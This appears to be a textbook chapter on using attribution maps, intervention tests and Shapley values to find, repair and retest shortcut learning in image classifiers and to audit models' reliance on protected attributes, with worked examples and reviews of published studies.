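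An intervention test can separate the cues because it changes one at a time. The engineer should remove the cue where it is present, add it where it is absent, and make a comparable but irrelevant change as a control. The control is needed because many misclassified inputs score close to the decision threshold, where almost any edit can change the prediction.

*HullProbe* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) measured how large this effect can be in classifiers that identify types of ship. The study divided each ship into six parts and replaced parts with the same part from another ship. When the other ship was of a different type, an average of 18% of swaps changed whether the classifier was right. When it was of the same type, 12% of swaps still did. About two thirds of the apparent effect therefore came from the editing itself or from ordinary variation between ships of the same type. Subtracting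 this leaves 6%, a figure that assumes both kinds of swap leave equally disruptive traces.

In the X-ray example, removing the word is easy because it sits on a plain black background. The results are:

| Change | X-rays | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "PORTABLE" from false alarms | 54 | 38 (70%) |
| Blank an equally large area elsewhere in the same X-rays | 54 | 3 (6%) |
| Add "PORTABLE" to healthy fixed scans that the model got right | 200 | 50 (25%) |
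| Add "STANDARD" to the same scans | 200 | 4 (2%) |
| Add "PORTABLE" to missed pneumonia on fixed scans | 40 | 22 (55%) |

38 of the 60 false alarms disappear, which supports the hypothesis. The model responds to this specific word, not to just any text in the corner. The last row also confirms that the word's absence contributed to more than half of the missed pneumonia cases, which no map of those X-rays could have shown.

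The other 22 false alarms need another explanation, because six never contained the word and 16 persisted after the engineer removed it. In some of the 16, a tube may be enough on its own to trigger the alarm, so the engineer should remove the word and the tube together before ruling out either. If the maps strongly highlight a cue but its flip rate is near zero, there is usually a backup cue like this, or the map isn't faithful.

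Even a well-controlled effect doesn't prove that the feature is a shortcut. On their natural ship photographs, Mohammad and Younis traced 46% of the corrected effect to the hull, which they regard as less distinctive than the structures above deck. They then combined one ship type's hull with another's upper structures. The classifier followed the upper structures 73% of the time and the hull only 4.8% of the time, and otherwise chose a third type. The hull mostly seems to support or weaken a decision, and someone who knows ships has to judge whether it may be legitimate evidence for some types.

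### Repairing the model

The most direct repair is to change the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. In the example, the engineer prints "PORTABLE" on a random half of the training X-rays, regardless of scanner or diagnosis, and retrains the model. This works when the cue is easy to add. For cues that are harder to add, such as the colour of a tissue sample, other methods adjust an existing model.

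Delzer and Bender compared five of them, giving correct cue labels to the four methods that need them. The figures below show percent accuracy on test images, averaged over the four combinations of cue and label. The face data are those with the watermark. In the tissue data, 98% of the cancer images came from one of two hospitals, while the healthy images came equally from both. The follicle data are microscope images in which size is a naturally occurring shortcut for maturity.

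| Method | What it does | Faces | Tissue | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 51.3 | 75.4 | 72.5 |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each combination | 57.5 | 81.8 | 82.7 |
| Group DRO | Retrains the whole model, with more weight on combinations it gets wrong | 56.3 | 81.0 | 79.2 |
| P-ClArC | Finds the direction in an inner layer that encodes the cue and removes it | 65.9 | 81.5 | 76.6 |
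| RR-ClArC | Retrains with a penalty for responding to that direction | 68.7 | 75.1 | 79.8 |
| CFKD | Adds generated images in which the cue changes but the true label doesn't | 79.6 | 75.4 | 83.9 |

CFKD had the highest average in six of nine comparisons. It uses an image generator to edit each picture until the classifier changes its prediction. An expert then checks whether the true label has changed. If it hasn't, the edited picture goes into the training data with its original label. In this study, a model trained on balanced data stood in for the expert, which is a generous assumption. Bender also helped to develop CFKD. The method didn't help on the tissue data, where accuracy on the worst combination fell from 42% to 36%.

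Results were usually worse when the labels for the cue came from SpRAy. With these labels, RR-ClArC scored only 57.0 on the faces and 68.8 on the follicles, the latter lower than the unrepaired model's score. Errors in finding the shortcut therefore make the repair less effective. Choosing the best version of a repaired model was also unreliable on most of the datasets, because the validation data had only two images of each rare combination.

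A shortage of data probably explains some of DFR's weak results. On the face data it had only eight training images per combination, and the original model had often memorised such images, so there was little error left to learn from. DFR came second on the follicle data, where it had 93 images per combination. An engineer who can collect even a hundred examples of the rare combinations may not need a more elaborate method.

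### Testing again

A repair can close the accuracy gap it was meant to fix and still ruin accuracy on the affected class. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, planted a visual pattern in one class of a set of small photographs. The unrepaired model was 94.4% accurate on images of that class without the pattern and 100% accurate on images with it. Repair with P-ClArC shrank the gap from 5.6 points to 0.2, but the two accuracies fell to 16.9% and 17.1%. Accuracy over all ten classes fell only from 94.0% to 88.3%, which greatly understates the damage to that class. P-ClArC did far better in Delzer and Bender's comparison, so its effect apparently depends heavily on the data and settings.

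A repair can raise overall accuracy while lowering accuracy on some images. In one set of skin lesion photographs, coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions. The unrepaired model was 61.5% accurate on images without patches and 87.5% on images with them. Further training on 20 cleaned images raised overall accuracy from 79.0% to 80.5% but cut accuracy on images without patches to 53.0%. Yang and colleagues' method kept that accuracy at 61.0% and reduced the gap between the two groups to 1.5 points. It computes integrated gradients inside the network, using the image containing the cue as the baseline and a cleaned copy as the input, then edits the layer where the scores suggest a change would help most.

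The retest therefore needs accuracy with and without the cue, for each class, as well as a repeat of the intervention test. It also needs new images, because the engineer chose the repair by studying the old ones. On 2,000 new X-rays, the original and repaired pneumonia classifiers make these errors:

| Patients | X-rays | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, fixed scanner | 1,300 | 25 | 30 |
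| Healthy, portable scanner | 200 | 58 | 24 |
| Pneumonia, fixed scanner | 100 | 41 | 23 |
| Pneumonia, portable scanner | 400 | 21 | 38 |
| All | 2,000 | 145 | 115 |

Adding "PORTABLE" to 200 healthy scans from fixed machines now changes 3 decisions, compared with 50 before the repair. False alarms fall from 83 to 54. The number of missed pneumonia cases barely changes (62 before, 61 after), but more of them are now on portable scans, where the word previously pushed the model towards the right answer. Patients with portable scans are the sickest, so doctors should decide whether the new model is an improvement. When the engineer adds a picture of a tube to the same 200 scans, 19 decisions change, up from 6. The repaired model therefore relies more on tubes than the old one did, and the engineer should investigate this next.

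Better-looking saliency maps are not good evidence that a repair worked. Mohammad and Younis tested this on ship classifiers with a planted shortcut, a red or blue tint on the hull that matched the label in 90% of the training images. They trained classifiers in five ways, including ordinary training with no correction, and repeated each three times. For each classifier, they measured the share of attribution scores that fell on the hull, which covered about 12% of the image. They also recoloured the hull and recorded the flip rate. RISE, in the table below, is a perturbation method that hides random parts of the image.

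| Training | Grad-CAM share | Integrated gradients share | RISE share | Flip rate | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Equal-sized groups | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Extra weight on earlier errors | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Group DRO | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| DFR | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.73 |

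The flip rate varied by 0.27 and closely tracked accuracy on the worst group, while no method's attribution share varied by more than 0.05. An engineer who relied on the maps would have thought that DFR had changed almost nothing, even though it had removed about two thirds of the measured reliance.

The maps did better at showing where to look. Grad-CAM gave the hull a share of the total score almost three times its share of the image area, and integrated gradients gave it between one and a half and two times. With RISE the two shares were exactly equal, as they would be if the scores were spread evenly, so it didn't locate the shortcut. Even the Grad-CAM result is only a hint that the classifier relies on the tint, because a classifier that ignores the tint may still need the hull to recognise the ship.

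The shares barely moved partly because a repair that halved every score in a map would leave the hull's share the same. Integrated gradients can measure how much the hull colour affects the output if the engineer uses the same ship with the other hull colour as the baseline. Only the hull pixels then differ from the baseline, so their scores add up to the change in output caused by recolouring. But running the model on both pictures and subtracting the outputs gives the same number with less work. A map can therefore suggest where the cause of an error might be, if the cause is in the picture, but the engineer has to change the feature to find out how much it matters.

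## How often attribution reveals a defect nobody suspected

The word "PORTABLE" was an easy cue to find because anyone who looked at the maps could read it. Other defects are harder to see, and the person looking may not know what to look for. Researchers have planted such defects in models to test whether the maps show them and whether people looking at the maps notice them.

### Planted backgrounds and wrong labels

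In a 2020 debugging study, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. When shown sky or bamboo with no animal, the network chose the class paired with that background 97% of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds.

They then compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two versions of the map that a faithful method should produce. They measured similarity with SSIM, the score used in the weight-randomisation test, where 1 means identical. The strict version puts all the weight on the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, and the other two scored below 0.08. The relaxed version weights the background by attribution scores for the same scene without an animal. The methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against this version.

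The relaxed scores make the methods look better than they are, because they partly measure whether a method scores the background the same way with and without an animal. The method with the best relaxed score (0.98) had one of the two worst strict scores (0.075). Still, most methods gave the background a lot of weight, which a reviewer could have noticed.

Wrong labels were much harder to detect. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared two maps of the same training image, one from a model trained on the correct label and one from a model trained on the wrong label. The two maps had a similarity of between 0.73 and 0.99. This isn't surprising, since the dog is in the same place whatever its label. An engineer looking for wrong labels would do better to list the training images whose label disagrees with the model's prediction, which works unless the model has memorised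 the wrong labels.

### Cues the reviewer doesn't know about

In the experiment with birds and dogs, the researchers knew that the background mattered, and every test picture had one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran experiments without this advantage in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. One task was to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development, with the cue on the pre-puberty X-rays. The other tasks used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

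To confirm that a model relied on a cue, the researchers calculated a "spurious score", a flip rate that counts changes in only one direction. They took images that lacked the cue and that the model assigned to some other class, added the cue, and measured the share that the model then assigned to the cue's class. If adding the tag changes the model's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 90 out of 100 such X-rays, the score is 0.90. The researchers treated a model as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every cue and class.

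They then compared maps from the two kinds of model, again with SSIM. The table gives the results for the hand X-rays. "Gradient methods" means plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. GBP stands for guided backpropagation.

| Maps compared | A high value means | Tag, gradient methods | Tag, GBP | Blur, gradient methods | Blur, GBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relying model on images with the cue, and an ideal map of the cue | The map finds a known cue | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
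| Relying and normal models on images without the cue | The map gives no warning of an unknown cue | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| Relying and normal models on images with the cue | The map raises false alarms | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The paper's rule of thumb is that a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. By this standard, the maps showed the tag fairly well when it was in the picture, but not the blur.

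The tag is a small patch of sharp lettering, so when a model relies on it, the attribution scores concentrate there and a person can read it. Blur is a relationship between neighbouring pixels across the whole background. Even a perfect map would only highlight the background, and the reviewer would still have to guess whether its colour, content or sharpness mattered. Someone who thinks of blur can test for it with the spurious score, by blurring a picture and rerunning the model.

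The exact figures for blur may be unreliable. The table here gives 0.13 to 0.21 for the blur models, but an appendix table that seems to report the same comparison with an ideal map gives 0.49 to 0.92. The point about guessing holds with either set of figures.

Normal models also appeared to rely on the tag. The similarity between their maps and the ideal map of the tag was 0.46 to 0.61 on the hand X-rays and up to 0.81 on the dog photographs. Sharp, high-contrast lettering probably gets high attribution scores in many models, as the watermark did in Clark and colleagues' experiment. The tag may also still shift a normal model's output a little, because a spurious score below 0.1 means only that the tag rarely changes the predicted class. An intervention test is therefore still needed when a map highlights the tag. Adebayo and colleagues add that the map should be computed on images that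 contain the cue, for the class that the cue is suspected of making more likely.

### What the similarity figures establish

The 2022 paper concludes that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag, but its figures support this only for guided backpropagation. Across the three tasks, that method's maps of ordinary images scored between 0.64 and 0.75 for similarity between models that relied on the tag and normal models, and its maps hardly depend on the model's weights anyway. The gradient methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity or barely more, so their maps differed considerably between the two kinds of model.

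But the low similarity scores don't show that a reviewer would have spotted the defect from the maps, because two normal models might differ just as much. If two normal models trained from different random starting weights also had a similarity of 0.37, a reviewer would learn nothing from the same score between a normal model and one with the defect.

In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) compared attribution maps from suspect models with those from normal ones. They trained 12 normal networks that differed only in their random seeds. A suspect model's anomaly score is the average distance between its map and the 12 normal maps, divided by the average distance between the normal maps. A method "detects" the suspect if the suspect's average score over 50 ordinary photographs is higher than that of every normal model.

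Four of the suspect models were trained on sets of photographs in which between 10% and 100% of the images had the class number printed in a corner. Integrated gradients detected all four, guided backpropagation detected two and Grad-CAM detected one. No method detected a model trained on photographs with blurred faces, or any of three models trained without images from one of the classes.

So maps of ordinary images can reveal that a model is unusual, but no more than that, at least with integrated gradients. Detecting this took a dozen normal copies of the same network, which someone auditing a single finished model won't have. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) makes such comparisons more statistically rigorous by ranking blocks of the image by importance and testing whether the rankings differ between models, but it also needs several models.

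Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the anomaly scores distinguished affected photographs from unaffected ones. For the model trained on blurred faces, the scores from integrated gradients did so with an AUROC of 0.85. The same method had detected nothing wrong with this model from ordinary photographs, so detection depended on which photographs were used.

The 2022 results for unknown cues use only images without the cue. Engineers can often look at maps of training images too, and if every pre-puberty X-ray in the training set has the tag, they will soon see it. The results therefore apply more directly to cues that are rare in the available images or invisible to the reviewer.

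### A more favourable measure

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to the similarity measure itself. They made artificial maps for an imaginary method that always highlights the cue when a model relies on it, and for one that produces only noise. In the comparison for unknown cues, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996, so the measure barely distinguished the two.

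This seems to contradict Adebayo and colleagues, who measured an SSIM of less than 0.001 between two images of random noise. The constant C in the SSIM formula probably explains the discrepancy. Suppose C is 0.0009 and the two maps are unrelated noise. If each map has a variance of 0.08, the main term of the formula is 0.0009 / 0.1609, or about 0.006. Rescaling the same maps to a variance of 0.00001 each raises the term to 0.0009 / 0.00092, or about 0.98. SSIM values from two studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers scaled their maps in the same way.

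Cardozo and colleagues propose a different test:

1. Train 100 models that rely on a planted cue and 100 that don't.
2. Compute maps for all of them.
3. Use the maps from 70 models of each kind to train a classifier that guesses which kind of model a map came from.
4. Measure its accuracy on maps from the remaining 60 models, where 0.5 is guessing.

With integrated gradients, the accuracy on simple drawings of shapes was 0.80 when the cue was a small square, 0.83 when it was a stripe and 0.72 when it was noise over the whole picture. On computer-generated pictures of solid objects, the accuracy was between 0.99 and 1.00. It stayed above 0.98 even for computer-generated pictures that didn't contain the cue and belonged to unrelated classes, although the researchers could see nothing in those maps that would have alerted a person.

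This is strong evidence that the maps contain information about the shortcut, but much weaker evidence that anyone could use them to find an unsuspected one. The classifier had learned from 140 models with known answers, half of which relied on the cue in question, and an engineer would already need to know the cue to build such a training set.

### A highlighted corner with nothing in it

*Introduction to Computer Vision* gives a more practical reason for optimism. It trained a small network to tell cats from automobiles, with a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the top left corner of every training image of an automobile. The network was 98% accurate on test images with the square and 63% accurate on those without it. The table shows how often the highest point of the map fell exactly where the square was, or would have been.

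| Model and test images | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model, square present | 0% | 0% |
| Relying model, square present | 96% | 100% |
| Relying model, square absent | 56% | 92% |

The last row is the most relevant here. When the square is absent, a map can still highlight the empty corner where it would have been, because a network that has learned to associate the square with automobiles can use its absence as evidence. An engineer who saw many maps peak in the same blank corner would have good reason to investigate, even without knowing about the square.

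It probably helped that the square was always in the same place, but that isn't always enough. Grad-CAM missed the absent red square in Bacha and George's sheep experiment, where the position was also fixed. The textbook's experiment is also small, with one model of each kind and 300 training images per class. An AI model wrote most of the book, though anyone can use the available code to repeat the test. According to the book, the maps expose a shortcut "only if you know to check".

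### Whether people notice

A map that contains a warning is useful only if someone acts on it. For the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and attribution maps, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend selling the model. The median ratings were:

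| Maps shown | Normal model | Model relying on backgrounds | Model trained on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The researchers conclude that people judged the models mainly by their predictions. The evidence is clearest for the model with wrong labels, which participants firmly rejected, overwhelmingly citing its predictions as the reason. For the model with the background shortcut, most participants said the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended the model anyway. Participants who saw integrated gradients maps gave it the same median rating as the normal model.

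The 2022 study had 200 participants and a control group that saw only predictions. Some participants were told about possible shortcuts and others weren't. Besides SmoothGrad maps, it tested a list of the most influential training images and TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a class is to a concept, such as "hospital tag", for which the user supplies example pictures. The median ratings, on a similar scale, were:

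| Shown with the predictions | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Relying model, not told | Relying model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The maps seem to have made participants doubt the model that relied on a shortcut, but not reject it. Among participants who hadn't been told about possible shortcuts, that model's median rating was 3 with maps, one point lower than without them, while the normal model's stayed at 4. Telling participants about possible shortcuts didn't lower the rating any further. Adebayo and colleagues call the maps ineffective because participants who saw them didn't reject the model, which is a fair description of a median of 3.

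Only TCAV led people to reject the model that relied on a shortcut, and only when they knew about possible shortcuts. TCAV scores a named concept, which is easier to act on than a bright patch in a picture, but someone has to think of the concept first. Professional engineers might have done better with all of these methods, since only 51 of the 200 participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners.

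### Searching automatically

Software can propose hypotheses when people struggle to think of the right one. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent that uses a language model to run experiments on an image model. SAIA suggests a feature that the model may rely on, generates or edits pictures to vary that feature, and records how the output changes. It then tests its conclusion on new pictures generated with and without the feature. If the outputs don't differ as predicted, it revises the hypothesis and starts again.

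In effect, SAIA automates the intervention tests of the error-tracing procedure, and it doesn't need a saliency map. Researchers used it to find that CLIP, a widely used image model, recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. They report that nobody had documented these dependencies before, so finding them is better evidence of discovery than finding a planted tag.

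The researchers also tested SAIA on 130 models with built-in dependencies. It did better than earlier agents that don't check their own conclusions, but its descriptions were less accurate when the dependency was weak or went against a stereotype, such as an apron detector that responds more to aprons worn by men. The language model's biases probably limit which hypotheses SAIA tests. SAIA used Claude Sonnet 3.5, which newer models have surpassed, so a current agent might do better. SAIA also depends on an image generator, which may draw rare subjects badly or be unable to reproduce a pattern that needs testing, such as a scanner's faint exposure pattern.

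Ten further models each relied on two features. Five needed both, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, and SAIA found both features in four of these models. For the other five, either feature was enough, and SAIA found both in only one model, probably because it stopped after finding one feature. Automatic search, like occlusion, therefore has trouble when a model has backup cues.

*SPELUNKA* (2026) instead looks for unexpected associations in models that link pictures to text. It uses automatic captions and a language model to put the associations into words. This requires no labelled groups or manual inspection, but it is likely to miss anything that captions don't mention, such as a slight blur.

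### Reading concepts inside the network

Other methods look for suspicious patterns in a network's inner layers. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) cut the images that a model assigns to a class into patches, and break the inner-layer values for these patches into about ten recurring patterns, or concepts. For each error, they compute a small change to the inner-layer values that would make the correct answer more likely, and record which concepts this change switches on or off.

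Suppose a model misses photographs of waterbirds on land. These birds still have the beaks and feet of waterbirds, so what the model lacks is probably the usual watery background. If correcting the misses tends to switch on a "sea" concept, and correcting false alarms tends to switch it off, the concept is suspect. Its score is

S = ½ × (net share of misses where the correction switches it on + net share of false alarms where the correction switches it off)

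For example, shares of 0.75 and 0.60 give a score of 0.675. In the waterbird data, concepts that scored above 0.55 consisted mostly of background, and suppressing the top-ranked ones raised accuracy on the worst group by up to 17.9 percentage points without retraining.

The method was less successful on photographs of faces, where the known shortcut for predicting blond hair was gender. The average correlation with gender was 0.16 for the flagged concepts and 0.12 for the others. Suppressing the top-ranked concepts still improved accuracy on the worst group by up to 10.4 points, so they did affect the model's decisions. But a reviewer might not have recognised them as gender. The method also needs correctly labelled examples that the model gets wrong, and these are scarce when the test data contain the same shortcut as the training data.

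Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for defects without needing examples of model errors. They train a second network to break a vision transformer's calculations into concepts, then measure how strongly each concept feeds into a class. They treat a concept as suspect if it is strongly connected to a class but rarely appears in pictures of that class. The method flagged graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, matching earlier findings.

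The paper shows discoveries for only those two classes, so it is hard to say how often the method would miss a shortcut or flag a harmless concept. The method also needs a person to interpret each concept, and its rule depends on the pictures used to count appearances. If most of those pictures contain the shortcut, such as a hospital tag on pre-puberty X-rays, the method will classify it as a legitimate cause. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by combining pictures from three collections. They also raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 48% to 71%, but they first sorted the training images by background, so this result only shows that they could remove a shortcut they already knew about.

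Concept scores can mislead in the same way as saliency maps. *Hide and Seek* (2026) increased the share of training images with a planted shortcut from 0% to 100%. As models relied more on the shortcut, their accuracy on clean images fell, and scores for the real concepts should have fallen too. For one concept-based method tested on photographs of faces, those scores instead tended to rise as clean accuracy fell (correlation −0.84), and they spiked when every training image had the shortcut.

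Some methods that appear to discover shortcuts need the auditor to list the candidates first. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), for example, locates several shortcuts in the same set of images, but only for sensitive attributes that the auditor has already named. That may be enough for a discrimination audit, but it won't reveal a shortcut nobody suspected, such as a hospital tag.

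An engineer with time for only one check should look at maps of randomly chosen training images from each class. If there is time for more, it is also worth running an automatic search, removing each confirmed cue from the test images, and searching again for backup cues.

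## Testing reliance when the protected attribute is an input

When sex, race or age is one of the model's input columns, the auditor already knows which feature to test. The procedure has four steps:

1. Change only the protected column of each application, rerun the model, and record the flip rate.
2. Compute attribution scores for each applicant, with the same baseline for everyone.
3. Average the protected column's scores within each group, keeping the signs.
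4. Compare the flip rate and the averages with the selection-rate gap.

The flip rate shows whether the column changes decisions. Changes in the scores also show the column's effect on applicants who are too far from the approval threshold for their decision to change. The comparison has to include the gap between groups because other columns may produce some or all of it.

### Changing only the protected column

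In an invented example, 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for loans, and the auditor reruns the model with every applicant's sex changed:

| Change | Approved originally | Gain a loan | Lose a loan | Approved after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record the women as men | 450 | 60 | 10 | 500 |
| Record the men as women | 600 | 10 | 80 | 530 |

Switching the recorded sex changes 160 of the 2,000 decisions, a flip rate of 8%, give or take about 1.2 percentage points. In 140 of these cases the applicant does better when recorded as a man, and in 20 when recorded as a woman. The original gap of 15 percentage points would fall to 10 if the lender recorded everyone as a man and to 8 if it recorded everyone as a woman. Direct reliance on sex therefore accounts for 5 or 7 of the 15 points, depending on which value the auditor picks, and the rest comes through other columns.

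*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) gave an early formal definition of this test and applied it to 20 versions of eight income and credit models. One, a decision tree designed to prevent discrimination by gender, had a selection-rate gap of only 0.52 points but a flip rate of 11.27%. The tree must have favoured women in some cases and men in others, so the effects nearly cancelled, as in the compensating rule described earlier.

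The test inputs were generated at random instead of taken from real applicants. Sex is then unrelated to the other columns, so proxies can't produce a gap, and the gap provably can't exceed the flip rate. The proof doesn't apply to real applicants, among whom the earlier rule that approves all full-time workers has a gap of 20 points and a flip rate of zero. Random inputs can expose reliance that real applicants rarely trigger, but an auditor who wants to know how many past decisions depended on sex has to use the actual applications.

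Flip rates for different attributes are hard to compare. Galhotra and colleagues count a decision as flipped if any other value of the attribute would change it, so an attribute with five categories has more chances to flip a decision than one with two. Testing several attributes together also adds chances. For the decision tree above, the flip rate was about 11% for gender and 36% to 37% for race and for marital status, but 77% when any combination of the three could change. Flip rates are clearer when reported separately for each pair of categories, such as Black applicants recorded as white.

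The edited application may also be unrealistic. The Adult census data have a relationship column with values such as "husband" and "wife". Changing only the sex column in a husband's record produces a woman listed as "husband", a combination that almost never appears in the training data. The auditor can repeat the test with both columns changed, but should report that result separately because it also includes the effect of the relationship column. In the German credit data, sex and marital status share one column, so editing it may change both.

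Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, illustrates why the attributes should first be changed one at a time. He trained a model on the Adult dataset, then changed everyone's sex, race and age group to those he classed as privileged. This flipped 8.0% of decisions: 7.1% went from approval to refusal and only 0.9% from refusal to approval. People over 40 tend to earn more in this dataset, so recording them as younger probably lowered their scores. In a second test, on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, changing only race flipped 2.7% of decisions, almost all from unfavourable to favourable.

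He also tested whether attribution scores could identify the decisions that flipped. For each person in Adult, he calculated the share of total attribution that fell on the protected columns. This share did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.265. Sex can receive a large share of the attribution for an applicant with no chance of approval, and even a small effect can change the decision in a borderline case. The change in the model's score when he edited the protected columns reached an AUROC of 0.963, but it had an advantage because the same edit defines a flip. Closeness to the threshold alone reached 0.883. Even so, the result is a good reason not to use the protected columns' share of the attribution as a substitute for the flip test.

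### Models whose answers vary

A system built on a language model may give different answers to the same application. If rerunning identical applications changes 6% of decisions, and changing the applicant's sex changes 7%, almost all of that 7% is noise. According to *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on clinical AI agents, a "flip rate" (the share of decisions that change) "is not a disparity estimate". The auditor therefore has to first measure how often decisions change between identical runs, using the deployed system's settings. A flip rate no higher than this baseline doesn't show that sex has no effect, because noise could mask a small one.

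The direction of the flips is more informative. Random variation should produce about as many flips in favour of women as in favour of men. *Instability Floors* recommends an exact McNemar test to check whether the imbalance is larger than chance would explain. If 18 of 25 flips favour men, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 4% of the time. With a floor of 6%, the auditor needs about 417 applications to expect 25 flips.

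### Averaging scores with their signs

Averaging absolute values hides which group benefits, as the compensating rule showed. Papanikou and colleagues found that the average absolute LIME score for sex on the Adult dataset was almost the same for women and men, although the women's scores were mostly negative.

Signed averages can also hide reliance on the protected attribute. If the model helps part-time women and penalises full-time women, their attribution scores for sex may average to zero. The auditor should report the share of positive and negative scores in each group alongside the average.

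### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

SHAP scores for a protected column depend on how the software fills in absent features. The marginal version draws their values from the background data regardless of the features that are present, while the conditional version draws them from people who share the present features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions are certain to agree only when the features are independent, which is rarely true of sex and the other columns in a loan application.

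Suppose a model reads only occupation. It outputs 1 for applicants in a certain occupation (O = 1) and 0 for everyone else. Half of all applicants work in that occupation, but 80% of men (S = 1) do. For a man in the occupation, the average output given each set of known features is:

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sex | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Occupation | 1 | 1 |
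| Both | 1 | 1 |

Averaging over the two orders gives these Shapley values:

- Marginal, sex: ½ × [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0
- Marginal, occupation: ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5
- Conditional, sex: ½ × [(0.8 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.15
- Conditional, occupation: ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.35

Both pairs add up to 0.5, the difference between this man's output and the average. The marginal scores show which columns the model's calculation uses, while the conditional scores measure how much each fact about this person helps to predict the model's output. Knowing that he is a man makes a favourable output more likely, because men more often have the right occupation.

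If half of the applicants are women, only 20% of the women work in this occupation. A woman in the occupation gets the same output as the man, but her conditional scores are −0.15 for sex and 0.65 for occupation. An auditor would be wrong to read the −0.15 as a penalty for being a woman, because changing her sex in the application would not change the output.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show with real data that conditional scores can credit a feature the model does not use. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years using age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index, which is closely related to waist size. Marginal scores for body mass index were zero, but conditional scores gave it some of the credit and reduced the credit for the other features.

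They argue that neither version is right in general. In one test, they ranked each loan applicant's features by score and set the top ten to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because their model was linear until its output was converted to a probability, and in a linear model a feature's marginal score is exactly how much the output falls when that feature is set to its average. In another test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, because it also gave credit to genes that the fitted model had left out in favour of correlated ones.

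*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) takes a firmer position, arguing that conditional averaging introduces causal effects that don't exist. That is a fair objection to reading the 0.15 above as an effect of sex on the model, but it doesn't make the number wrong as a measure of association. The two papers mostly disagree about which question people want a Shapley value to answer.

To support a claim of direct reliance, the auditor should use the marginal version and say so in the report. This version can still give zero when effects cancel, so it supplements the flip test but can't replace it. The conditional version avoids the impossible combinations of features that the marginal version creates, but it requires an estimate of how all the features vary together. Chen and colleagues made this estimate by assuming that the features follow a joint normal distribution, which can't be true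 of a feature with only two values, such as sex.

### Splitting a gap into parts

SHAP scores can also describe where a difference between groups arises. Because each person's scores add up to their output minus the baseline output, and the baseline is the same for everyone, it cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. The difference between the groups' average outputs is therefore the sum of one part per feature:

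partᵢ = (men's average score for feature i) − (women's average score for feature i)

In an invented example, the average estimated probability of repayment is 0.62 for men and 0.50 for women, with a baseline of 0.56:

| Feature | Women's average score | Men's average score | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0.02 |
| Working hours | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0.10 |
| Income | −0.03 | +0.03 | 0.06 |
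| Missed payments | +0.03 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Total | −0.06 | +0.06 | 0.12 |

Working hours contribute most to the gap, while missed payments reduce it. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) reach the same result another way in *Explainability for fair machine learning*. They multiply the model's output for each person by a weight that is positive for one group and negative for the other, then compute Shapley values for the weighted output. Averaging these values over everyone gives the parts in the table.

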